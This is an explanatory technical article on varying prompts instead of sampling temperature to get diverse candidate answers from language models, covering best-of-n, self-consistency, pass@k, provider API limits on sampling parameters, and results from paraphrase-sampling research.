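# Varying the prompt instead of the temperature to get diverse candidate answers

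## Generating many candidates and choosing one

A language model or an image model can produce many different outputs for the same request. Someone who wants a slogan, working code or a usable picture can therefore ask for twenty and keep the best, and a program can do the same automatically. Each complete output is called a *candidate*. The method needs no retraining, and the amount of output grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. It helps only if the candidates differ in ways that matter, since twenty near-copies of a wrong answer are about as useful as one.

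The usual way to get more varied candidates is to raise the *temperature*, which makes the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens more even. The alternative is to keep the temperature the same and give the model a slightly different *instruction* for each candidate. Here, the instruction is everything the model receives before it starts to generate, including the user's request and any text around it. An altered copy is called an *instruction variant*.

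### Sampling and temperature

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the instruction and whatever text it has generated so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, appends it to the text and starts again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. For an instruction $x$ and an output made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per step:

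$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The instruction appears in every factor, so a change to it can change every score at every step. Temperature comes in later, once the model has computed the scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0:

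| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but the order of the three tokens is the same in every row. It would be the same at any positive temperature $T$, because the ratio between two probabilities is $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, which is above 1 whenever $z_i$ is larger than $z_j$. Raising the temperature makes an unlikely token more probable but never puts it ahead of a likelier one. A new instruction can change the order. If a model is asked to prove a theorem, "Let" might be its most likely first word, but if the instruction adds "argue by contradiction", "Suppose" may well move to the top.

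Two other common settings also leave the order unchanged. Anthropic's *Create a Message* defines `top_k` as limiting each draw to the K most probable tokens, and `top_p` as adding up the probabilities from the largest down and cutting off the remaining tokens once the sum reaches a chosen level. In the example at temperature 1, a `top_k` of 2 and a `top_p` of 0.9 both remove the third token and leave the other two with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Temperature, `top_p` and `top_k` are together called *sampling parameters*.

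Temperature doesn't change which tokens are more likely at a single step, but it can change which complete outputs are more likely. It does so only to some extent, and only through its effect on the probabilities at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. The output that starts with B has probability 0.4, and the two that start with A have 0.3 each. At temperature 0.5, the first-step probabilities become 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, so each output that starts with A has a probability of about 0.35 and is more likely than the one that starts with B.

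Small increases in the chance of drawing a bad token also add up over a long text. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing a token that ruins the answer, a 500-token output avoids such tokens about 61 per cent of the time. At 0.5 per cent per step, that falls to about 8 per cent. Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities at every step, including those where only one token makes sense, such as a closing bracket or a digit in a sum.

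Most image generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. They usually have no temperature setting, but new starting noise produces a different image. Users can therefore get varied candidates by either changing the noise or changing the prompt.

### Choosing from the pool

In *best-of-n*, a program generates n candidates and keeps the one that a verifier rates highest. A *verifier* is anything that judges a candidate. For code, it may be a set of unit tests, which run the code and compare the results with the correct ones. For formal mathematics, it may be a proof checker. Where no such mechanical test exists, people use a reward model trained to predict how humans would rate an output, or they ask a language model to judge.

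*Self-consistency* does not need a verifier. The model reasons its way to an answer several times, and the program returns the most common final answer. The right answer does not need a majority, only more votes than any single wrong answer. If 40 per cent of the candidates are right and the rest are spread over many different mistakes, the right answer will win once there are enough candidates. But if another 45 per cent all make the same mistake, adding candidates makes that mistake more likely to win. The program must also be able to tell when two answers match, so the method suits numbers and multiple choice but hardly suits essays.

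A third term, *pass@k*, is a measurement and not a way of choosing. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct, so it shows what a perfect verifier could achieve with that pool. Best-of-n with a fallible verifier will usually fall short of it. If each of n independent candidates has the same chance $p$ of solving a given problem, the chance that at least one does is

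$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$ and ten candidates, this comes to 0.89. With $p = 0.01$, ten candidates give 0.10, and it takes a hundred to reach 0.63.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting in an average over problems can mislead badly. Consider a model that always solves half of a test and never solves the other half. Its average chance is 0.5, from which the formula would predict 0.999 for ten candidates, while the true pass@10 is still 0.5. Researchers who want to estimate pass@k from data usually generate $n \ge k$ candidates for each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that k candidates picked at random from the n include a correct one:

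$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten candidates are correct and k = 5, the result is about 0.78. The test's pass@k is the average of these figures over all the problems.

### Why the candidates come out alike

Samples from one instruction are independent once the instruction and the model are fixed, so the formula applies to them. But if the model puts nearly all of its probability on one approach, and that approach fails on the problem at hand, $p$ is close to zero and further draws add little. At $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success in a hundred candidates is less than 10 per cent.

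Much of this concentration comes from *post-training*, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Before it, the model has learned to imitate a huge and varied body of writing, in which one question gets many kinds of answer. Developers then train it on chosen example answers, and afterwards use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward from human ratings or automatic checks. A common version maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model's starting distribution $\pi_0$. The distribution that solves this problem exactly is

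$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward. Because the reward sits in an exponent, modest differences become large ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, two answers that began equally likely end up at odds of about 148 to 1 if one earns 0.5 more reward than the other. In theory, two answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions. Actual training runs on a finite number of samples, though, and an approach that the model rarely tries rarely gets the chance to earn anything.

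Raising the temperature does little to change a distribution like that. If the leading token's score is 8 points above that of its only alternative, its probability is 0.9997 at temperature 1 and still 0.98 at temperature 2. The higher temperature also adds randomness at steps where the top tokens already had similar scores, whether or not a different choice there would lead to a different idea.

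When the model reliably gets the right answer, as it might for the product of 17 and 24, the candidates don't need to vary. Lack of variety is a problem when the model's favoured approach is wrong or when the user wanted a range of ideas.

### Three ways of varying the instruction

*Paraphrase sampling* generates candidates from reworded versions of the same request. A *prompt ensemble* pools the outputs from a set of instructions for one task that differ in more than wording, for example in the strategy, role or worked example they give the model. *Conditioning jitter* makes new, small random changes to the input's text or numerical encoding for each candidate.

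All three can raise the odds of getting a good answer on problems where one version of the instruction does poorly and another does well. They also risk *drift*, where the altered instruction changes the task and its candidates may be good answers to a question the user never asked. Temperature does not carry this risk in the same form. A developer can also combine varied instructions with a higher temperature, if the model accepts one.

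### Limits on temperature in current APIs

Many of the strongest hosted models no longer let developers freely adjust the temperature. Developers' programs send instructions and settings to these models through an interface called an API, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted the settings that their APIs accept.

OpenAI's limit on temperature depends on *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove `temperature` and `top_p` from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users cannot choose a temperature for those two models. Turning reasoning off to get the temperature back is probably not worth it on hard problems, which are the ones where people most want many candidates.

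The rule is older than GPT-6. Developers comparing models in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* found that reasoning models generally accepted no sampling parameters, except GPT-5.2 at effort "none", its default. Defaults can cause some confusion. A user complained in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, that GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature when the request left reasoning unspecified, whereas GPT-5 did not.

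Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7, whose release Axios covered in April in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On that model and later ones, any non-default value of `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k` returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Opus 4.7 rejects these values even when reasoning is off, as it is by default. Reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. It is also always on in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic tells developers to omit all three parameters for those models in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The restriction has reached the cheaper models too. Code that sets the parameters for Haiku 4.5 can fail on its successor, Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 7 October 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release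 notes*.

Some older Claude models still accept a temperature. Sonnet 4.6 does, because Anthropic warned on 3 November 2026 that its text watermark might be missing from Sonnet 4.6 outputs if the request sets a non-default temperature, and the warning would be unnecessary if the model refused such requests. AWS's *Request and Response* specifies that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either `temperature` or `top_p`, but not both, on Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic scheduled the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 from its own API for 30 November 2026.

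OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, drops these parameters without returning an error, so users may not notice the limit. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a request to Sonnet 5 that sets a temperature succeeds but the setting has no effect, and the same is true for Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared low and high temperatures on these models through OpenRouter would be comparing two identical settings, and could easily conclude that temperature does not matter.

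Even when users can't set the temperature, the provider still samples, so repeated requests give different candidates, and best-of-n and self-consistency work as before. Anthropic notes that even temperature 0, which people used to get repeatable results, never guaranteed identical outputs. The company recommends using prompts instead of sampling parameters to guide the model's behaviour. This is general advice on steering a model, and Anthropic offers no evidence with it that changing the prompt produces a better pool of candidates. On models without these parameters, the instruction is the main thing a user can still vary from one candidate to the next. People who run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines can set any temperature, and they can also alter the numerical encoding of the input directly, which a text-only API does not allow.

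## When varied instructions raise the chance of success

Varied instructions help best-of-n most when the variants fail on different questions, and they can hurt when one variant is simply worse than another. Both effects follow from a short calculation. It assumes a perfect verifier, so best-of-n fails on a question only if all the candidates are wrong. (The calculation does not apply to self-consistency.)

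### The basic inequality

Let $f_k(r)$ be the chance that one candidate from variant $k$ fails on question $r$, and suppose a program generates $N$ candidates, one from each of $N$ variants. On any given question the candidates succeed or fail independently, so the chance that all of them fail is the product of the separate chances. The overall failure rate is the average of that product over the questions, which the symbol $\mathbb{E}_r$ stands for:

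$$P_{\text{varied}} = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{N} f_k(r)\Big]$$

As with pass@k, the multiplication has to come before the averaging.

The natural comparison is with a program that uses variant $k$ alone for all $N$ candidates and so fails at the rate $\mathbb{E}_r[f_k(r)^N]$. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means connects the two. It states that the $N$th root of the product of $N$ non-negative numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. For the numbers $f_1(r)^N, \dots, f_N(r)^N$, that root is exactly the product in the formula above, so

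$$\prod_{k=1}^{N} f_k(r) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_k(r)^N$$

Averaging both sides over the questions gives

$$P_{\text{varied}} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_k(r)^N\big]$$

The varied pool therefore fails no more often than its variants do on average when each generates all $N$ candidates alone. The two failure rates are equal only when, on every question, all the variants are equally likely to fail. This also holds with fewer variants than candidates, because a variant can appear in the list several times.

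A program could also pick a variant at random for each candidate. Its failure rate lies in between:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{N} f_k(r) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_k(r)\Big)^N \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_k(r)^N$$

Choosing variants at random does at least as well as the average variant working alone, and giving each variant a fixed share of the attempts does at least as well as choosing at random. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove the left-hand inequality for a training method that makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. They compare one answer from each copy with the same number of answers from a single model of average ability. Their proof depends only on the copies' chances of success, so it also applies to one model given different instructions.

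### Two variants with opposite strengths

Suppose half of the questions are of type 1 and half of type 2. A candidate from variant A is correct with probability 0.50 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2. Variant B has the opposite strengths, 0.02 on type 1 and 0.50 on type 2. (A might tell the model to work forwards from what it knows, and B to work backwards from the goal.) With ten candidates, the failure rates are:

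| Source of the ten candidates | Type 1 | Type 2 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.1% | 81.7% | 40.9% |
| A or B at random each time | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Five from A, five from B | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A single candidate is correct 26 per cent of the time on average, whether it comes from either variant or a random mixture, so testing one candidate per question would show no difference between them. With ten candidates, the even split fails about a fourteenth as often as A alone, and A would need 143 candidates to match it. Nearly all of A's failures are on type 2 questions, where each further candidate has only a 2 per cent chance of being correct. On type 1 questions, the first few candidates usually include a correct answer, so the rest add little.

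Random choice does slightly worse than the even split because it sometimes takes most of the ten candidates from the wrong variant. The even split fails about 43 per cent less often. *UpSkill* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on a gain of this form for a model that has learned k strategies and produces one candidate from each. Both bounds depend on how much a reader could infer about the strategy from the output, and are zero if the outputs look the same whichever strategy the model was supposed to use.

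The even split still costs something on every question. On type 1, A alone fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the split 2.8 per cent, because half of the candidates come from a variant that is nearly useless there. The same holds in general, because a product of $N$ failure chances can't be smaller than the smallest of them raised to the power $N$:

$$\min_k f_k(r)^N \le \prod_{k=1}^{N} f_k(r)$$

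For any particular question, at least one of the instructions used alone would do as well as the varied pool or better. A varied pool is useful because the best instruction differs between questions and the user doesn't know which one it is. A user who could tell the two types of question apart would use the better instruction for each and fail on only 0.1 per cent of questions.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, reach the same formula for two "modes", or ways of solving a problem. They also consider a model that chooses between the modes itself. Such a model may use each mode half of the time across all questions but strongly favour one mode on a single question. They show that these preferences make repeated sampling worse, on average, than choosing the mode for each candidate by coin toss, and that the coin toss is worse than splitting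 the candidates evenly between the modes whenever the modes differ in success rate.

Wu and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Two search methods can solve it: depth-first search follows one line of attempts to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search advances many lines together. With limits on how far each search could go, some puzzles could be solved by only one method. Models trained on both methods tended to use mainly one on any given puzzle, and balancing the training data only partly corrected this. Wu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each method and took half of the candidates from each. As the calculation predicts, pass@1024 rose, by up to 8 per cent on ordinary puzzles and up to 20 per cent on puzzles they had picked because only one method worked, while pass@1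 was about the same or slightly lower.

However, they enforced the two modes by training. They consider prompting for a strategy unreliable, because models often don't follow an instruction to use a method they would rarely choose. If the model ignores the difference between A and B, they have the same failure chances and there is no gain.

### The same problem in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this question long before language models, when they considered running several separately written programs side by side, for example to shut down a nuclear reactor. If either of two programs can trigger the shutdown, the system fails only when both do. For two candidates, the average of the product splits into two parts:

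$$\mathbb{E}_r[f_A f_B] = \mathbb{E}_r[f_A]\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_B] + \operatorname{Cov}_r(f_A, f_B)$$

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to fail on the same questions, and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. In the example above, if failures were unrelated, two candidates would both fail on 0.74 × 0.74, or 54.8 per cent, of questions. Two candidates from A both fail on 60.5 per cent, because if one draw fails on a question, the next probably will too. With one candidate from each variant, both fail on 49.0 per cent, which is lower than if their failures were unrelated.

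*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that better-than-independent results of this kind are possible in theory when teams use different development methods. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. I expect that assumption to be just as hard to justify for prompts, since a question that is hard under one wording is usually hard under another. The two mirror-image variants are therefore close to a best case.

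If two variants are equally good when each is used alone with the full budget, mixing them beats either one as long as they differ at all in where they fail. This holds even without a negative covariance.

### When a variant is merely worse

If B's success rates are half of A's, at 0.25 on type 1 and 0.01 on type 2, then five candidates from each variant all fail on 43.4 per cent of questions, compared with 40.9 per cent for ten from A. The inequality still holds, because ten from B would all fail on 48.0 per cent, which makes the average of the two variants 44.5 per cent. But for a user who already has A, the relevant comparison is with ten candidates from A, and the mix fails more often than they do.

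B's low quality is only part of the reason. If its strengths were swapped, so that it had a success rate of 0.01 on type 1 and 0.25 on type 2, its average quality would stay the same, but the even split would fail on only 12.2 per cent of questions. A weak variant can be worth its share of the candidates if it does better on the questions where the main instruction does badly.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several models on 80 mathematics problems with two prompts, labelled "single" and "multi". For Claude, the "multi" prompt seems to have been simply worse. Claude solved eight problems only with "single" and one only with "multi", a difference that chance would produce about 4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy in geometry was 100 per cent with "single" and 75 per cent with "multi". Adding the "multi" answers to the "single" ones would have gained one solved problem, and a second attempt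 with "single" might have gained as many. For GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, the results with the two prompts were not statistically distinguishable.

In Littlewood and Miller's analysis of software, if there are five programs to build and three methods available, the pattern AABBC is better than AAABC, "all things being equal". But Littlewood and colleagues point out that things are often not equal. Pairing the best method, A, with a very different method, B, may produce a less reliable system than building both programs with A, because B's programs fail too often everywhere. Two methods that are each worse than A and B can also make the best pair, if their weaknesses overlap less.

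*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared equally large sets of candidate solutions to mathematics problems. The sets had the same expected quality per solution but covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches gave a higher pass@k and better best-of-n results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini. In a further test, training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives successfully, so an instruction to use geometry adds little if the model can't do the geometry.

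### A theorem with two conditions

*Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a theorem on when varied instructions beat a fixed one. The paper was later revised as *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2026). A program draws a variant at random for each candidate, and the theorem compares this with using the original instruction, whose failure chance is $f_0(r)$. The revised theorem has two conditions, given here without the further averaging over settings such as the random seed.

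*Dispersion* requires the variants to differ in how often they fail. For some fixed $\mu > 0$, and on every question that is not hopeless under all variants,

$$\mathbb{E}_k\,\big|\log f_k(r) - \mathbb{E}_j \log f_j(r)\big| \ge \mu$$

This is the average distance between a variant's log failure chance and the mean for that question. Logarithms are convenient because failure chances multiply.

*Fidelity* requires every variant to be nearly as good as the original when it works alone. For some $\epsilon$ from 0 up to but not including 1, and for every number of candidates $N$,

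$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_k(r)^N\big] \le (1+\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_0(r)^N\big]$$

Fidelity to the original question matters here only because it affects the success rate. The verifier checks each candidate against that question, so a candidate that performs a different task counts as a failure.

Under these conditions, the theorem bounds the failure rate of the varied pool, $P_{\text{div}}^N$, in terms of the rate for the original instruction, $P_{\text{reg}}^N$:

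$$P_{\text{div}}^N \le \frac{P_{\text{reg}}^N - P_{\text{reg}}^{\infty}}{1 + C_N} + P_{\text{div}}^{\infty}$$

The terms with $\infty$ are the shares of questions that remain unsolved no matter how many candidates the program generates. Because $C_N$ grows at least in proportion to $\mu^2 N/(1+\epsilon)$, the varied pool's advantage should widen with more candidates.

The two numerical cases show how demanding the conditions are. In both, A is the original instruction. When B has the opposite strengths, the dispersion is 0.34 on both types of question and $\epsilon$ is zero. When B is simply worse, the dispersion is 0.20 on type 1 but only 0.005 on type 2, where most of the failures are. The worse B also violates the fidelity condition. On its own, it fails 1.17 times as often as A with ten candidates and 2.8 times as often with a hundred, and the ratio keeps growing with $N$, so no single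 $\epsilon$ works for every $N$. A modest loss of quality per candidate can therefore violate the condition badly when $N$ is large.

The printed bound is also too strong. Let A succeed at 0.5 on type 1 and never on type 2, and let B do the reverse. Both conditions hold, with a dispersion of 0.35 and $\epsilon = 0$. With ten candidates, A fails on 50.05 per cent of questions, and 50 per cent are beyond it for good. The bound therefore puts the random mixture's failure rate below 0.05 per cent, but the true rate is $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6 per cent. The error comes from subtracting $P_{\text{reg}}^{\infty}$, which the proof doesn't justify when the variants can solve questions that the original never can. If the original has some chance on every question, both $\infty$ terms vanish and the problem disappears, leaving

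$$P_{\text{div}}^N \le \frac{P_{\text{reg}}^N}{1 + C_N}$$

Even then, the proof's expression for $C_N$ contains a term in $N$ minus a term in $\sqrt{N}$, with unspecified constants, so it can be negative when $N$ is small. The theorem supports a claim about large pools, but it can't be used to predict results for a pool of ten.

It also doesn't show that variation beats the best single instruction. The 2025 version says that altered inputs should "always perform better", with the caveat that the conditions sometimes fail in practice, but this is a comparison with the original instruction, averaged over questions. On a particular question, one variant alone may do better than the whole pool, as A did on type 1. An instruction that is better than the original on nearly every question may well be the better choice for all the candidates.

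### From baking tips to verbatim repetition

Since the gain in the theorem depends on $\mu^2/(1+\epsilon)$, Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between diversity and fidelity. Larger changes to the instruction tend to increase the differences between variants, but they also tend to make each candidate worse. To test this, the researchers added text of five grades of relevance to mathematics and programming questions. For mathematics, the grades were:

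| Grade | Added text |
|---|---|
| 1 | A baking tip, such as adding cinnamon for warmth |
| 2 | General study advice, such as drawing a concept map |
| 3 | An idea for solving the question, without the full working |
| 4 | The question restated in other words |
| 5 | The question repeated word for word |

A language model wrote the additions. For grade 1, it was prompted to ignore the question and offer a baking suggestion. The programming version replaced the study advice with general problem-solving advice (such as looking for patterns) and the mathematical ideas with coding approaches (such as using a recursive function).

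Performance was weak with baking tips, somewhat better with general advice and best with solution ideas. It fell with restatements of the question and fell further with verbatim repetition. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results with irrelevant text to low fidelity, because off-topic text lowers the quality of each candidate. They attribute the drop with restatements and repetition to low dispersion, because a near-copy of the question barely changes the model's behaviour and an exact copy gives every candidate the same input.

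That explanation fits the theorem, but the grades differ in more than relevance. A solution idea gives the model a head start that a restated question does not, and it could improve every candidate even if they all received the same one. Another of the group's experiments helps separate the two effects. GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems with the help of 1, 50 or 100 different ideas from GPT-3.5-turbo. More ideas gave better results, and a single idea did noticeably worse, so variety among the ideas seems to matter as well as their content. With only one idea, a bad suggestion would also spoil every candidate.

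Differences in the wording of answers are a poor guide to dispersion in success rates. Ba and colleagues prove that the difference in success rates between several versions of a model can be as large as the difference in their outputs, on a matching statistical measure, but never larger. It can also be zero, since two instructions may produce proofs with hardly a sentence in common and still fail on exactly the same questions.

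A variant's relevance to the task doesn't reliably predict its fidelity either. In the group's benchmark tests, random lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" improved pass@k, although they had even less to do with programming than study advice does. To decide whether to include a variant in the pool, a developer has to measure which questions the model solves with it.

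## Rewording the request

In paraphrase sampling, a program obtains several reworded versions of the user's request, generates one or more candidates from each, and pools all the candidates so that a vote or a verifier can pick the answer. Every version is supposed to ask for exactly the same thing, so any gain has to come from the model's sensitivity to wording.

### Writing the paraphrases

A language model usually writes the paraphrases, and often the same model then answers them. The simplest method is one call per paraphrase, with a prompt such as "Paraphrase the following math problem". These calls all start from the same instruction, so they can return nearly identical sentences.

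A program can instead ask for all the paraphrases in one call. The model then has the earlier paraphrases in its context when it writes the next one, which makes repeats less likely. The extra call also uses little compute compared with the calls that produce the answers. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) used this method in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, instructing the model to keep the meaning, the answer choices, the required format and any references to images.

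Small models may struggle to reword a long question all at once. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a workaround in which the model paraphrases each sentence separately several times and the program combines the versions in every possible way. A question of four sentences with three versions of each gives 81 paraphrases, though many of them share most of their sentences.

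*Back-translation* uses a translator instead of a paraphraser. The program translates the request into another language and back. The wording changes because most sentences have several reasonable translations.

### How much the wording can matter

In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how wording affects GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They generated 40 answers to each problem at temperature 0.7 and called the share of correct ones the *solve rate*. Then they had the same model paraphrase each problem and measured the solve rate again.

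For one problem, the solve rate rose from 5 per cent to 100 per cent after paraphrasing. The answers to the original wording were scattered, and the most common one, with 20 per cent of the votes, was wrong. In another problem, Jenna has four roommates, and the model must work out what each person will pay per year if they split a monthly electricity bill of $100. Five people share the bill, so the answer is $240, but 80 per cent of the model's answers were $300, which is the share for four people. When the paraphrase described Jenna as sharing an apartment with four other people, the solve rate was 95 per cent.

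That paraphrase arguably made the question clearer. Other changes look trivial. On one algebra problem, the solve rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent when "Find A+B" became "Find the sum of A and B" and a typesetting command for fractions was replaced with a near-equivalent. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to see what the good paraphrases had in common.

Over the whole set, 11.7 per cent of paraphrases raised the solve rate by more than 25 points, and 13 per cent lowered it by more than 25 points. With 40 answers to each wording, chance alone would produce a gap that large for at most 2 or 3 per cent of problems, so most of these changes are real. Some of the losses occurred because the paraphrase left out a condition. Replacing the user's wording with a single paraphrase is therefore slightly more likely to cause a large loss than a large gain.

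### Splitting 40 samples between paraphrases

To spread that risk, Zhou and colleagues divided a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases. They always generated 40 answers per question and returned the most common one, as in self-consistency, but the 40 came from one, two, four or eight paraphrases. They tested 300 questions from each benchmark, except for AQuA, where they used 254. The results for GPT-3.5, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

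| Source of the 40 samples | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | MATH (competition problems) | MMLU (mathematics part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 76.3 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| One paraphrase | 72.2 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 48.4 |
| Two paraphrases | 76.0 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 52.8 |
| Four paraphrases | 77.7 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 56.0 |
| Eight paraphrases | 79.3 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 55.6 |

One paraphrase was about 4 points worse than the original on every benchmark, while eight were 0.5 to 3 points better. Three points on 300 questions is only nine questions, so the result on any one benchmark is weak evidence, but the pattern is similar across all four.

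The GSM8K figures also show where the gain came from. The original wording had a solve rate of 50 per cent or less on 31.3 per cent of the problems. Accuracy on these hard problems was 24.5 per cent with the original wording, 27.7 per cent with one paraphrase and 39.4 per cent with eight. The remaining problems were ones that the original always got right, because a solve rate above one half guarantees the vote. Rewording could only do harm there. In points of the overall score, the two effects work out as follows:

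| Source of the 40 samples | Gain on hard problems | Loss on the rest | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase | 1.0 | 5.1 | −4.1 |
| Eight paraphrases | 4.7 | 1.7 | +3.0 |

More paraphrases therefore helped in both ways. (The split is slightly unfair to the original wording, since some problems counted as hard only because of bad luck in the first 40 samples. The net change does not have this problem.)

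Variety can't explain all the results. Llama-2-70B scored 10.5 per cent on MATH with the original questions and 24.6 per cent with a single paraphrase of each, although all 40 samples then came from one wording. The paraphrases may have put the questions into a form that this model handled better. Using eight paraphrases raised the score only a little more, to 28.1 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues explain that a vote benefits from a mixture of good and bad paraphrases because good ones tend to concentrate votes on the correct answer, whereas bad ones usually scatter them over many different mistakes. Suppose that 20 samples from a good paraphrase include 18 correct answers, and 20 from a bad one include two. The correct answer then has 20 of the 40 votes. If the bad paraphrase's 18 errors are spread over six different answers, none of them comes close, but if all 18 are the same, the vote is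 nearly tied. In Zhou and colleagues' data, scattered errors were much more common than errors concentrated on one answer, though whether varied instructions help voting in general is disputed.

### Learning from good paraphrases

Zhou and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards helpful paraphrases by showing it examples. They paraphrased training problems with known answers and measured the solve rate for each wording. They kept pairs in which the paraphrase's solve rate was at least 30 points higher than the original's, then included eight such pairs in the prompt that asked for new paraphrases.

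The guided paraphrases were better on average. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 72.2 per cent with one unguided paraphrase, 77.9 per cent with one guided paraphrase and 80.2 per cent with eight guided ones. But the examples contain information about which wordings lead to correct answers, and the ordinary self-consistency baseline had no labelled data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran another comparison in which both methods also received four worked solutions. GPT-3.5 still did better with eight guided paraphrases than with self-consistency, scoring 82.0 per cent against 80.0 on GSM8K and 57.6 against 51.6 on MATH. GPT-4, tested on 100 questions per benchmark, did equally well with both methods on GSM8K and got two to four more questions right with guided paraphrases on each of the other benchmarks.

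This reduces the advantage but does not remove it, because the paraphrasing method still had its eight extra examples. The unguided rise from 76.3 to 79.3 per cent is smaller, but it is a fairer test of variety.

A developer could use the same labelled data to search for a better paraphrasing instruction. Zhou and colleagues found one this way on AQuA, but it did worse than the eight examples when they used it on GSM8K. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) later used a similar search, with training questions from both GSM8K and MATH, to refine its paraphrasing prompt.

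### Paraphrases without random sampling

In the experiments above, the candidates differed because of both the wording and random sampling. In *Self-Para-Consistency*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed the randomness by using *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, so all the variety came from the wording. They reasoned that random sampling sometimes picks improbable tokens that cause errors in the reasoning, so a few high-probability candidates could replace many randomly sampled ones.

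GPT-3.5 first wrote two paraphrases in a single call. It then wrote a short Python program to solve the original question and one for each paraphrase, and the most common of the three results was the final answer. Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary self-consistency, in which the model also wrote programs. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, and SVAMP and ASDiv are also sets of word problems:

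| Method | Candidates | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 1 | 76.8 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary samples, temperature 0.7 | 5 | 82.0 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary samples, temperature 0.7 | 10 | 83.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 60.6 |
| Original and two paraphrases, greedy | 3 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 66.3 |

On GSM8K, the scores were effectively tied, at 83.8 and 83.4, but paraphrasing used only three candidates plus the paraphrasing call, while the other method used ten. On GSM-Hard, paraphrasing was 5.7 points ahead.

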